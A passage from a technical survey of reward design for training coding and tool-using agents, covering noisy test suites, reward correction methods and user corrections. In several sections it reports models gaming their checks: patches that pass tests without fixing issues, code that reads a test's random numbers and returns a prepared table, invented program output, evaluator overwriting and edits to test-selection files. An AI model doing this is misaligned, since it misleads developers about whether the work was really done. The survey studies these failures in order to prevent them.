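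GRPO also needs comparable steps. Identical states are rare in terminal work, so the trainer compares the first actions of all the attempts with one another, then the second actions, and so on. The match is rough, because the third action may be opening a file in one attempt and running the tests in another.

After 250 training steps on tool use, the agent scored 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.19 with the outcome alone. The test was AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. After 120 steps on controlling a computer through its screen, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. Wang and colleagues tested screen control on tasks from the training set, so these scores don't show how well the agent would do on new ones. Running the judge also takes extra computing power.

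In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added the hint loss to training on tasks with known answers. This agent outperformed agents trained on the outcome alone or on the outcome plus votes. For the maths problems without tools, however, the judge could see the correct answer while it wrote hints for failed attempts. It was told not to reveal the solution, but its hints could still carry information from the answer key, which the other methods used only to mark attempts right or wrong.

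### Corrections and rewards that fail in different places

The judge in OpenClaw-RL has to infer what a person wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the person name a better action instead. They combined these corrections with a proxy reward, which describes the task only approximately. A self-driving car could be accurately rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing, but those events are rare. Rewarding speed would give more frequent feedback but encourage recklessness. People also sometimes choose poor actions when they correct the agent, and teaching it a whole task this way would take too many corrections. Jiang and colleagues argue that the two signals are generally wrong in different situations, so each can make up for errors in the other.

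Their method, ICoPro, trains a model to estimate the value of every available action, which is the total reward that should follow from it. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Training repeats three phases:

1. In the data-collection phase, the agent acts and a person looks at short stretches of its behaviour. In each stretch, the person can pick one moment and name a better action, or leave the stretch alone if nothing was wrong.
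2. In the fine-tuning phase, the trainer adjusts the values until the agent would choose the person's action in a set share of the corrected situations.
3. In the propagation phase, the trainer updates the values from the proxy reward while continuing to penalise departures from the corrections.

The penalty in the last two phases is a margin loss:

loss = highest (value + margin) among all actions − value of the person's action

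The margin is 0 for the person's action and a fixed positive number for every other action. Suppose the car's estimates of value are 2.0 for braking, 2.5 for keeping its speed and 3.0 for overtaking. If the person chose braking and the margin for the other actions is 1, the loss is (3.0 + 1) − 2.0 = 2.0. The loss falls to zero once the estimate for braking is at least 1 higher than the estimate for either alternative.

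The third phase spreads the effect of each correction. The trainer moves the value of an action towards its proxy reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. If a correction raises the value of braking at a junction, the actions that led to the junction also become more valuable, although nobody labelled them. For situations without a correction, the trainer uses as a label the action that a slightly older copy of the model would choose. These artificial labels reduce the number of corrections needed and make training more stable.

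Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari video games and simulated highway driving, with corrections from both simulated and real people. They report that it matched people's preferences better and needed less data than the comparison methods, across proxy rewards of varying quality. When the corrections were flawed, the proxy reward helped the agent overcome the flaws.

The argument fails if both signals are wrong in the same situations. If the person who wrote the reward and the person who gives corrections both misread 03/04/2026 as 4 March, combining their signals only reinforces the mistake. The method also has to compare every available action, which is possible for a video game with few moves but not for all the replies a language model could write. A hint avoids this problem because the model's own probabilities, computed with the hint in its context, show which tokens to prefer.

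### Contradictions weighted by outcomes

Outcomes can also help a trainer decide which side of a contradiction to trust. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses outcomes this way, called step-level self-consistency GRPO.

They began with an experiment on why models make false statements while reasoning. A larger model checked a small model's answers to 2,500 questions, found the false step in each wrong answer and, where the error was factual, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, got about a third of the answers wrong. In about two thirds of those cases, it answered the separate question correctly, so it had the knowledge but made the error during a longer argument. When this happens, its other attempts at the same problem are likely to contain the correct statement, and comparing the attempts can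 expose the false one.

With eight attempts at a problem, the method works as follows:

1. The trainer divides each attempt into steps.
2. For each step, the model being trained reads each of the other seven attempts and marks whether it entails the step (+1), is neutral (0) or contradicts it (−1).
3. The trainer multiplies each mark by 0.8 if the other attempt reached the right answer and by 0.2 if it did not. The sum is the step's consistency score.
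4. It calculates how many standard deviations the score lies above or below the average for the steps of that attempt, and multiplies this number by 0.05.
5. In attempts with a positive advantage, it adds the result to 1. In attempts with a negative advantage, it subtracts the result from 1. This gives a weight, which it keeps between 0.8 and 1.2.
6. It multiplies the attempt's advantage by the weight for each step.

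With weights of 0.8 for correct attempts and 0.2 for incorrect ones, one correct attempt counts as much as four incorrect ones. If two correct attempts entail a step and five incorrect ones contradict it, the step scores 2 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = +0.6, whereas a simple vote would go against it by five to two.

The outcome still determines whether training reinforces or discourages a step. If an attempt has an advantage of +1, a step whose consistency is two standard deviations below the attempt's average gets +0.9. If the advantage is −1, a step two standard deviations above the average gets −0.9. When all the attempts have the same outcome, every advantage is zero, so the contradictions have no effect.

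The table shows scores averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of factual accuracy. SEED-GRPO, the best of the other methods tested, adjusts the advantage of whole attempts according to how much the sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Model | GRPO | SEED-GRPO | Step-level consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.77 | 45.46 | 47.26 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.27 | 64.98 | 65.99 |
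| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.25 | 44.01 | 45.51 |

The gains over GRPO range from 1.7 to 3.5 points. AIME 2025, a benchmark with only 30 problems, accounts for 2.4 of the 3.5 points. The score there rose from 26.67 to 43.33 per cent, which is five more problems solved.

The adjustment that contradictions make to the outcome reward also has to be small to improve results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 85.4 per cent on MATH-500 when Hu and colleagues set the factor in step 4 to 0.05, 82.8 when they raised it to 0.2, and 84.8 with plain GRPO. Without the scaling and the limits on the weights, the model scored 76.0, below its 78.0 before training.

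One reason may be that the model's marks are often wrong. When Hu and colleagues checked them against GPT-4.1's, the two models agreed on 95 to 97 per cent of steps marked entailed but only 71 to 76 per cent of those marked contradicted. The comparisons also made each training step 43 to 46 per cent slower.

Hu and colleagues did not test the method on agents that use tools, where comparing steps would be harder. A mathematical fact is the same in every attempt, but an agent changes its environment as it works. "The date test fails" can be true in one attempt and false in another where the agent has already fixed the bug. A trainer that compared only the text would count this difference as a contradiction.

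### Quality scores and local penalties in a large training run

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger system, which the Chinese electronics company used to train two models on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. The coding reward starts from the tests. For some tasks, a grader model also scores the solution and the way the agent worked:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

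Multiplying the scores gives 0.72 to a passing patch with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0 to a failing patch whatever its other scores. In this respect, multiplying is safer than adding, because a favourable judgement can't make up for a failed test. It also provides a training signal when every attempt passes, since the attempts can differ in quality.

For the remaining coding tasks, the grader compares all the attempts in a group and moves credit from the weaker passing attempts to the stronger ones. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Quality factors of 1 and 0.5 from the grader change these advantages to 1.0 and 0.5, and the total stays at 1.5. The trainer counts an attempt as a failure if the grader confirms that it used a leaked solution.

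Xiaomi trained its smaller model on code with and without this comparison. Without it, the model's attempts quickly grew longer, more of them reached the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. In separate audits, Xiaomi found that models trained without it increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed validation or added speculative workarounds, all of which could help a patch pass its tests. Models trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

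Neither adjustment addresses errors within an episode, such as a malformed tool call in an attempt that later succeeds. For these, Xiaomi built a penalty module that pairs detection rules with actions. The rules detect problems such as garbled text, repetition, calls to unavailable tools and infrastructure failures. The action for each rule can exclude the affected text from training, change its advantage or only record the event. Excluding infrastructure failures prevents the model from being penalized for a server crash.

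Formatting and tool-call errors have a separate scheme, which depends on how the attempt ended:

| Advantage of the attempt | Tokens with an error | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | No reinforcement | Slightly more reinforcement |
| Negative | A stronger penalty | A slightly weaker penalty |

The trainer rescales the advantages of the other tokens to keep the batch's total positive and total negative advantage the same, within limits. If a tenth of the positive advantage belongs to faulty tokens, the trainer removes it and multiplies the rest by 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11. If a tenth of the negative advantage belongs to faulty tokens and the trainer doubles their penalty, it multiplies the rest by 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89.

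Under this scheme, Composer would have gained nothing by deliberately making broken calls, because a broken call in a failed attempt gets a larger penalty than the rest of the attempt. Excluding infrastructure failures could still create a similar loophole, because an agent could learn to cause failures that count as infrastructure failures and so avoid the penalty for failing the task.

### Penalties for outdated and invented values

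Sometimes an agent's action contradicts the user's latest instruction. In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for users who change their minds. In one conversation, the user asks the agent to set an alarm for 07:00 and turn on Bluetooth, then changes the alarm to 06:30. The agent writes itself a short summary at each turn, listing the current goal and the confirmed values. It keeps the old time in the summary but marks it as out of date.

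The reward has three layers:

| Layer | Main rewards | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Up to 2.5 for tool calls that match a reference list | 0.5 for each return to a superseded value; 0.8 for each invented value |
| Action | 0.3 for each distinct call after the first, up to 0.9 | 1.0 for each call to an unavailable tool; 0.5 for each excessive repeat |
| Outcome | Up to 4.0 for completing a chain of dependent calls; up to 2.0 for switching to a new request | None |

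A value counts as invented if it appears in neither the user's messages nor the tools' results. The trainer adds the layers' scores, giving the outcome layer half weight, and deducts a small amount for malformed replies. If the agent makes the same call twice in a row, the trainer sets the reward to −2.

In the alarm conversation, an agent that sets 07:00, turns on Bluetooth and then sets 06:30 makes three matching calls. It earns 2.5 from the belief layer and 0.6 from the action layer, for a total of 3.1. If it later sets the alarm back to 07:00, only three of its four calls match, so the belief reward falls to 1.875. A penalty of 0.5 for using the old value brings the total to 1.975.

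The rules can miss incorrect values. A call matches if it uses the right tool and the right argument names, so a call with the wrong time can still match. The penalties are meant to catch incorrect values, but the one for superseded values applies only if the agent has already used a newer value. An agent that leaves the alarm at 07:00 after the user asks for a different time avoids this penalty because it never used the new time.

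Zhu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and averaged nine scores from three sets of tool-use tests.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three layers | 64.0 |
| Without the outcome layer | 62.3 |
| Without the action layer | 62.1 |
| Without the belief layer | 57.4 |
| Format penalty only | 61.0 |

Over three training runs, the full system averaged 63.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the differences are larger than the usual variation between runs. The action and outcome layers helped when the belief layer was present, but without it the agent did worse than with no layers at all. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent with no reward for accurate tool calls overfits to the rewards for behaviour.

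The table doesn't show how much the penalties for outdated and invented values contributed, because the belief layer also contains the reward for matching calls. In the paper's main comparison, the full system scored 64.0 and an agent without the summaries scored 61.5, but both trained with the full reward, so this comparison doesn't show the penalties' contribution either. In addition, a language model simulated the tools during training.

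A direct test of combining all three signals would train an agent on outcomes, corrections and contradictions, then remove each in turn. None of the five systems was tested this way. The clearest comparisons cover two signals at a time, votes and hints in OpenClaw-RL and outcomes and consistency in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

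## Whether errors in tests and checkers spoil training

Researchers disagree about how much a faulty check harms training, and Gupta and Joshi collect results at both extremes. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of a model's mathematics questions. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when all the rewards were correct. In another study, a model trained with a check that had one consistent fault solved only 0.6 per cent of its arithmetic problems. The disagreement matters for coding agents because their test suites are often wrong.

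### How often test suites are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of coding tasks taken from real issues in open-source projects, each with a reference patch known to fix the issue. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same inputs, and counted the patch as wrong only if the results differed. A wrong patch passed the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 per cent). One such patch applied encryption settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test.

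Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5 per cent, from an earlier version of this audit. The figure fell when Rajan found that the supposedly wrong patches on three of the tasks were the real fix. It rises to 57.8 per cent with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it depends on the attacker's skill as well as the tests. The sample was 49 of the first 50 tasks in the dataset, all from two projects, and may not represent the rest.

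OpenAI looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. According to Rajan's summary, it audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found such tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them. These tests make a task look hard, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI also estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repair of that benchmark in which engineers rewrote or retired 480 of its 731 public tasks, by Rajan's count. Rajan's attacker still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 repaired tasks.

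Task sets built for training have the same fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of one such set, SWE-Gym. Two AI models looked for tests that require details the task never states, then wrote patches that follow the instructions but differ in those details. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48 per cent), the tests rejected a correct patch, and both models confirmed 963 of these cases.

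For tool use, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of scripts that grade agents' work, in which thirteen frontier models exploited the scripts at rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent. Hardening the scripts cut exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering agents' task completion rate.

Most of these audits count faulty tasks, while J depends on the share of an agent's wrong attempts that pass and the share of its right attempts that fail. A task can accept one cleverly contrived wrong patch and still reject every wrong patch that an agent would write unprompted. Rajan came closer to training conditions by examining attempts from SWE-smith, a dataset used to train a coding agent, whose developers had kept these attempts because they passed. Rajan ran 873 of them beside the reference fix, and 19.4 per cent gave a different result on a case that the issue describes. Many of the differences were harmless,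 such as a change in ordering. A model reviewer, whose labels no person checked, judged 6.9 per cent of the attempts to be wrong fixes. One of these wrong fixes detected the random numbers that the test generated and returned answers from a prepared table.

Repairing tests to block wrong patches can make them reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests for this purpose, 61.9 per cent of them also rejected the reference patch.

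### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a check passes 25 per cent of wrong attempts and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, and that chance alone decides which. A right attempt then earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one earns 0.25. If a share s of the attempts is right, the average reward is:

0.90s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.65s

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. On average, that leaves:

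- right attempt: 0.90 − (0.25 + 0.65s) = 0.65(1 − s)
- wrong attempt: 0.25 − (0.25 + 0.65s) = −0.65s

With a perfect check, the two values would be 1 − s and −s, so the errors have multiplied both by J = 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. If a quarter of the attempts are right, the average lead of a right attempt falls from 0.75 to 0.49, and the average shortfall of a wrong one from 0.25 to 0.16. Training still pushes in the correct direction, but less strongly.

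GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors raise from 0.433 to 0.492 in this example. The gap between right and wrong attempts drops from 1 ÷ 0.433 = 2.31 to 0.65 ÷ 0.492 = 1.32, or 57 per cent of its full size. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so the gap would be 65 per cent of its full size.

These are averages over many groups, and a single group can produce a misleading update. If 25 per cent of wrong attempts pass, a group of eight wrong attempts has a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that passes (1 − 0.75⁸), which is enough to cause such an update. Because the errors are random, these updates tend to cancel out, but this takes more attempts.

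### The change of direction at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into a prediction about the whole course of training. In the simplest version, the model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a problem, with probability w of being wrong. For small updates, GRPO changes w at the rate:

change in w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the effect of training depends on the sign of J. The model makes fewer mistakes over time if J is above 0, shows no systematic change if J is 0, and gives wrong answers more often if J is below 0.

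According to Rad and colleagues, errors slow training but don't change its end result as long as J is positive. They estimate that training with a check whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

They tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and reversing test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the training data.

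| J | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The change of direction is abrupt and occurs where the formula predicts. At a J of −0.1, the model lost nearly all the ability it started with. In the third row, the model still improved even though the check rejected 70 per cent of correct programs.

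The experiment provides less evidence about whether errors change where training ends up. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the final scores still apart, and Rad and colleagues do not claim to know whether the scores would have met. A developer with a fixed budget who uses the noisier checker still gets the lower score. Many trainers also add GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. With a weaker reward signal, the model settles closer to the reference model, so more steps can't close the gap.

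The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, and their formula suggests one reason. When the model is right 13 per cent of the time, the check with only false negatives passes about 4 per cent of attempts, and σ is 0.19. The check with only false positives passes about 74 per cent, and σ is 0.44. Dividing J by σ gives 1.56 for the first check and 0.68 for the second, so the first produces the stronger early signal. In groups of eight the advantage is smaller, because most groups under the first check contain no pass. For a hard task, then, a check that is too strict does less damage than one that is too lenient by the same amount.

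### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, it can try to undo them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a backward correction:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With 25 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, a pass counts as (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.15 and a failure as (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.65 ≈ −0.38. The expected rewards are then:

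- right attempt: 0.90 × 1.15 + 0.10 × (−0.38) ≈ 1
- wrong attempt: 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × (−0.38) ≈ 0

On average, each attempt gets the reward a perfect check would have given it. An individual reward can still be badly wrong, because an incorrect attempt that passes now gets 1.15.

The correction has no effect if the trainer applies it before GRPO's usual calculation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The corrected rewards, 1.15 for a pass and −0.38 for a fail, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so GRPO converts them to the same +1.73 and −0.58 it would give without the correction. This happens for any group, because the correction only shifts and scales the rewards, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that calculation and use the corrected rewards directly as the advantages.

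A second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each passing attempt by that rate and each failing one by the rate minus 1, here 0.10 and −0.90. The average weight for a right attempt is 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0. For a wrong one it is 0.25 × 0.10 − 0.75 × 0.90 = −0.65. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely, which makes right ones more likely. This method does not divide by J, which would magnify every reward when J is small. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates, the backward correction performed worse when the trainer overestimated the error rates, while the forward correction hardly changed.

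The benefit was modest when the errors were real. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with a rule-based checker and sent some of the answers it rejected to a small language model to estimate how many of the rejected answers were correct. Adding the forward correction raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Replacing the checker with the language model lowered scores for all four models, by as much as 11.5 points. This supports the outcome-only camp's preference for rule-based checkers over language-model judges, at least where an answer key exists.

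Both corrections assume that the error rate does not depend on what the model writes. A test suite breaks this assumption because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

### Training on leaky and hardened tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured the effects of such repeated errors. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. It used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extension with about 105 tests per exercise.

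Zhang trained two sets of models with GRPO on the same 250 exercises. Both sets started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and used the same random seeds and 400 training steps. In the leaky condition, a program earned its reward by passing the original tests. In the hardened condition, it had to pass the additional tests instead. Zhang repeated each condition five times and used the additional tests to score all the models on exercises they had not trained on.

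The hardened models finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The scoring used the same kind of tests the hardened models had trained on, so any bias should have favoured those models.

The leaky tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points without a matching change in ability. A developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model.

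Some of that inflation was not an error. Chuyifei Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones. Only 47.6 per cent were clearly wrong. The rest failed for reasons that did not prove they had a bug, including faults in the additional tests. With two other models, the shares were 45.4 and 62.8 per cent, so a large part of the leaked reward still went to programs with real bugs.

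Rewarding real bugs did so little harm because they gave the model no general trick to learn. The bugs looked like honest mistakes, each tied to one exercise, and an error that passes the tests for sorting a list does not help on the next exercise. The wrong programs were already present in samples from the untrained model, and their share of the rewards did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

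Developers can also easily find the test suites that let through the most wrong code before training begins. Zhang took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Exercises with higher counts tended to be the ones where training later rewarded more wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

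The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that write single functions, and Zhang doesn't claim that it holds for larger models. A coding agent has far more ways to pass a test, and a more capable model may find tricks that a small one can't.

### A false positive that the model can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models such a trick. They distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the question or the answer. A model can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

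Gupta and Joshi used sums with several decimal numbers because they could check the answers exactly and measure true accuracy throughout. Two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, started at about 20 per cent of the maximum reward and reached about 90 per cent with a correct check. In one condition, the check also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to a final 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent without the fault.

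A small example shows how training gets there. Suppose four attempts at a sum turn out as follows:

| Attempt | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a correct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a Python program and invents the output | No | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Works through the sum | Yes | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Works through the sum | No | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Works through the sum | No | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

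Early in training, working through the sum gives the right answer, and so earns a reward, only about one time in five, while writing the program earns a reward every time. Over many groups, the model shifts to writing the program and loses the ability to do the arithmetic, even though the check never rejects a correct sum.

When the trigger was "Certainly" instead, the model put the word at the start of its answer and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 64.3 per cent and then levelled off. By then almost every attempt contained the word and passed, so the attempts in each group all got the same score and the model had nothing more to learn from them.

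Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a correct check would give to the attempts containing it. In the table, "python" appears only in the first attempt, so its conditional advantage is −0.58. A trigger that appeared only in the second attempt would have a value of +1.73. In further experiments with three-token phrases, common triggers led to collapse when their values were negative and to a plateau when they were positive. Rare triggers with negative values usually disappeared before the model could exploit them.

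J cannot predict this collapse. A check that wrongly accepts "python" but never rejects a right answer has a J of 1 minus its false-positive rate, which is never below 0. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, learning could therefore stall but not reverse. The formula fails here because it assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas one kind always passed and the others never did.

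A lower error rate in the checker also does not guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a check that accepted answers within a fixed relative distance of the truth, and accuracy reached a plateau. They then accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This check made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot.

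Systematic false negatives did less harm. In the most extreme case, the check rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

With a correct check on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued, because once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty check has no influence and all the learning comes from the correct one. Preventing the collapse required a correct check on every second step.

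### What the distinction explains

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can write its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They review 58 studies and find that the distinction between exploitable and other false positives accounts for most of the apparent conflict.

| Error in the check | Exploitable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals of test results, J above 0 | No | Slower learning |
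| Weak tests for short exercises | Not in the runs so far | Higher training reward, almost no change in ability |
| A judge model that accepts stock opening phrases | Yes | 94 per cent of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| A judge model that sometimes accepts empty answers | Yes | 5 of 10 training runs collapsed |
| An evaluator that the model can overwrite | Yes, if the model finds out how | One model cheated in 99.9 per cent of attempts and solved 1.2 per cent of the problems |

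The last three errors were weaknesses in the judge or the training setup that the models discovered, unlike planted triggers such as "python". Whether a model discovers such a weakness depends on what it already tends to write. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only two of eight models learned to overwrite their tests through reinforcement learning alone.

Both kinds of error are possible in the booking episode. A suite that never tests the date 03/04/2026 accepts a patch that wrongly reads it as 4 March. That false pass is useful in this one repository, but the agent learns little from it that it could use elsewhere. If the agent can edit the file that controls which tests run, as the agent at Amazon did, the same edit may work on every task. Composer's broken tool calls also worked across tasks. Developers should therefore first repair the errors that let wrong attempts pass in the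 same way on different tasks, even if task-specific errors are far more common.

For the same reason, an audit before training can miss the worst faults. An error that affects one attempt in a thousand barely changes J, but it can become common during training if attempts that trigger it always earn the reward and honest attempts seldom do. To catch it, a developer has to keep running a more trustworthy check on passing attempts as the agent changes.

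### Results that remain unexplained

The distinction does not explain every result. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30 per cent of questions. With 30 per cent errors in each direction, J is 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. The Qwen model in the same study withstood reversed rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Tolerance evidently depends on the model, but nobody has a formula for predicting it.

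Cai and colleagues gave their check a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a false-negative rate of 5 or 45 per cent, depending on the format of the answer. J was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, and the model could have avoided the higher false-negative rate by changing how it wrote its answers. Without correction, its average score still fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, whereas Egashira and colleagues' experiments would have suggested slower improvement rather than a decline. With the forward correction, the score rose to 31.9 per cent.

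Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a random reward ignores the answer, so its J is 0 and the model should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo2 gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the Qwen result. Clipping may strengthen habits that the model already had, the model may have seen the test questions before, or strong models may improve this way for some other reason. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematics benchmark doesn't show that a check is sound.

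Some errors fit neither category neatly. If an answer key contains the wrong answers that the model tends to give, the model has no trigger to insert, but the errors favour answers it already gives. Gupta and Joshi report that such keys lowered performance by 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. The forward correction failed on these keys even when it used the true error rates. A majority vote can create the same problem when a model's most common answer is wrong.

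Nearly all this evidence comes from single answers and short programs. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none that trained agents and measured the effect of errors in their checks. In the closest experiment, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models move through toy environments, which were small grids drawn in text. The reward the agent received differed from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one grid, the agent was meant to race a boat around a circuit and earned points for crossing arrows. GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained on the task, ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow.

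Çağatan and Zhao then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to quickly find a routine that earned reward, and they repeated it before discovering the intended behaviour. This resembles an exploitable false positive spread over many steps. However, the designers built the flaw into the reward, and a real test suite may have no flaw that is so easy to exploit repeatedly. Rajan mentions that a project on real repositories, Arctic-SWE, strengthened the tests in three sets of coding tasks and reported better training results, but he gives no figures.

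## Whether a correction shows that the agent was wrong

People make mistakes when they correct an agent, just as developers do when they write tests. "You changed the wrong function" may point to a real error, but people also object when they have changed their minds, when the agent missed a wish they never expressed, or when they have misunderstood the result. A trainer who scores every objection as −1 penalises the agent equally in all four cases. Silence is also ambiguous, because the user may have approved the work or never looked at it.

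Suppose the booking user reacts to the agent's edit in one of these ways:

| Reaction | What happened | Was the edit wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "You changed the wrong function" | The edit broke dates elsewhere in the program | Yes |
| "Let's show the month as a word instead" | The user changed the requirement after seeing the result | Not when the agent made it |
| "We never touch shared code before a release" | The user had not mentioned this rule | The agent couldn't have known, but could have asked |
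| "It still shows 4 March" | The user is looking at an old copy of the page | No |
| No reply | The user approved, or has not looked | Unknown |

Designers can reasonably disagree about the third row. A designer who wants satisfied users would penalise the edit to teach the agent to ask first. But the edit was sound given what the agent had been told, so a designer who wants to score skill would not penalise it.

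People interrupt agents for several reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes participants who stepped in because a web agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others stepped in because the agent had gone against a preference they had not included in their instructions, and some stopped it to prevent a mistake it had not yet made. RLIF, the robot method that gives −1 to the action before an intervention, would penalise the agent's action in all of these cases.

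### What SWE-chat recorded

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of how developers respond to coding agents. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves the transcript of each session, links it to a commit (a saved set of changes to the project) and records which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. The researchers' software searches GitHub for public repositories that use the tool and downloads the logs. By September 2026 it had collected almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls.

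To label the messages, two of the researchers first classified 100 by hand. They agreed on 80 of the 90 that they labelled independently. They then tested several language models against these labels and chose a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, to label the rest. It read each message together with the conversation before it and chose one of four labels:

- **correction**, if the user redirects the agent, supplies missing information or changes the requirements
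- **rejection**, if the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what should replace it
- **failure report**, if the user says that the result doesn't work
- **non-pushback**, for anything else, such as a new task or a question.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 per cent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent.

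The 45.7 per cent figure is not an error rate, partly because Baumann and colleagues' definition of pushback includes changes of mind. Their instructions to the labelling model give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a stricter definition in a study of coding-agent users. It excludes information that the agent could not have had, and counts a change of direction only if something the agent did prompted it. Under this definition, the second and third reactions in the table above would probably not count.

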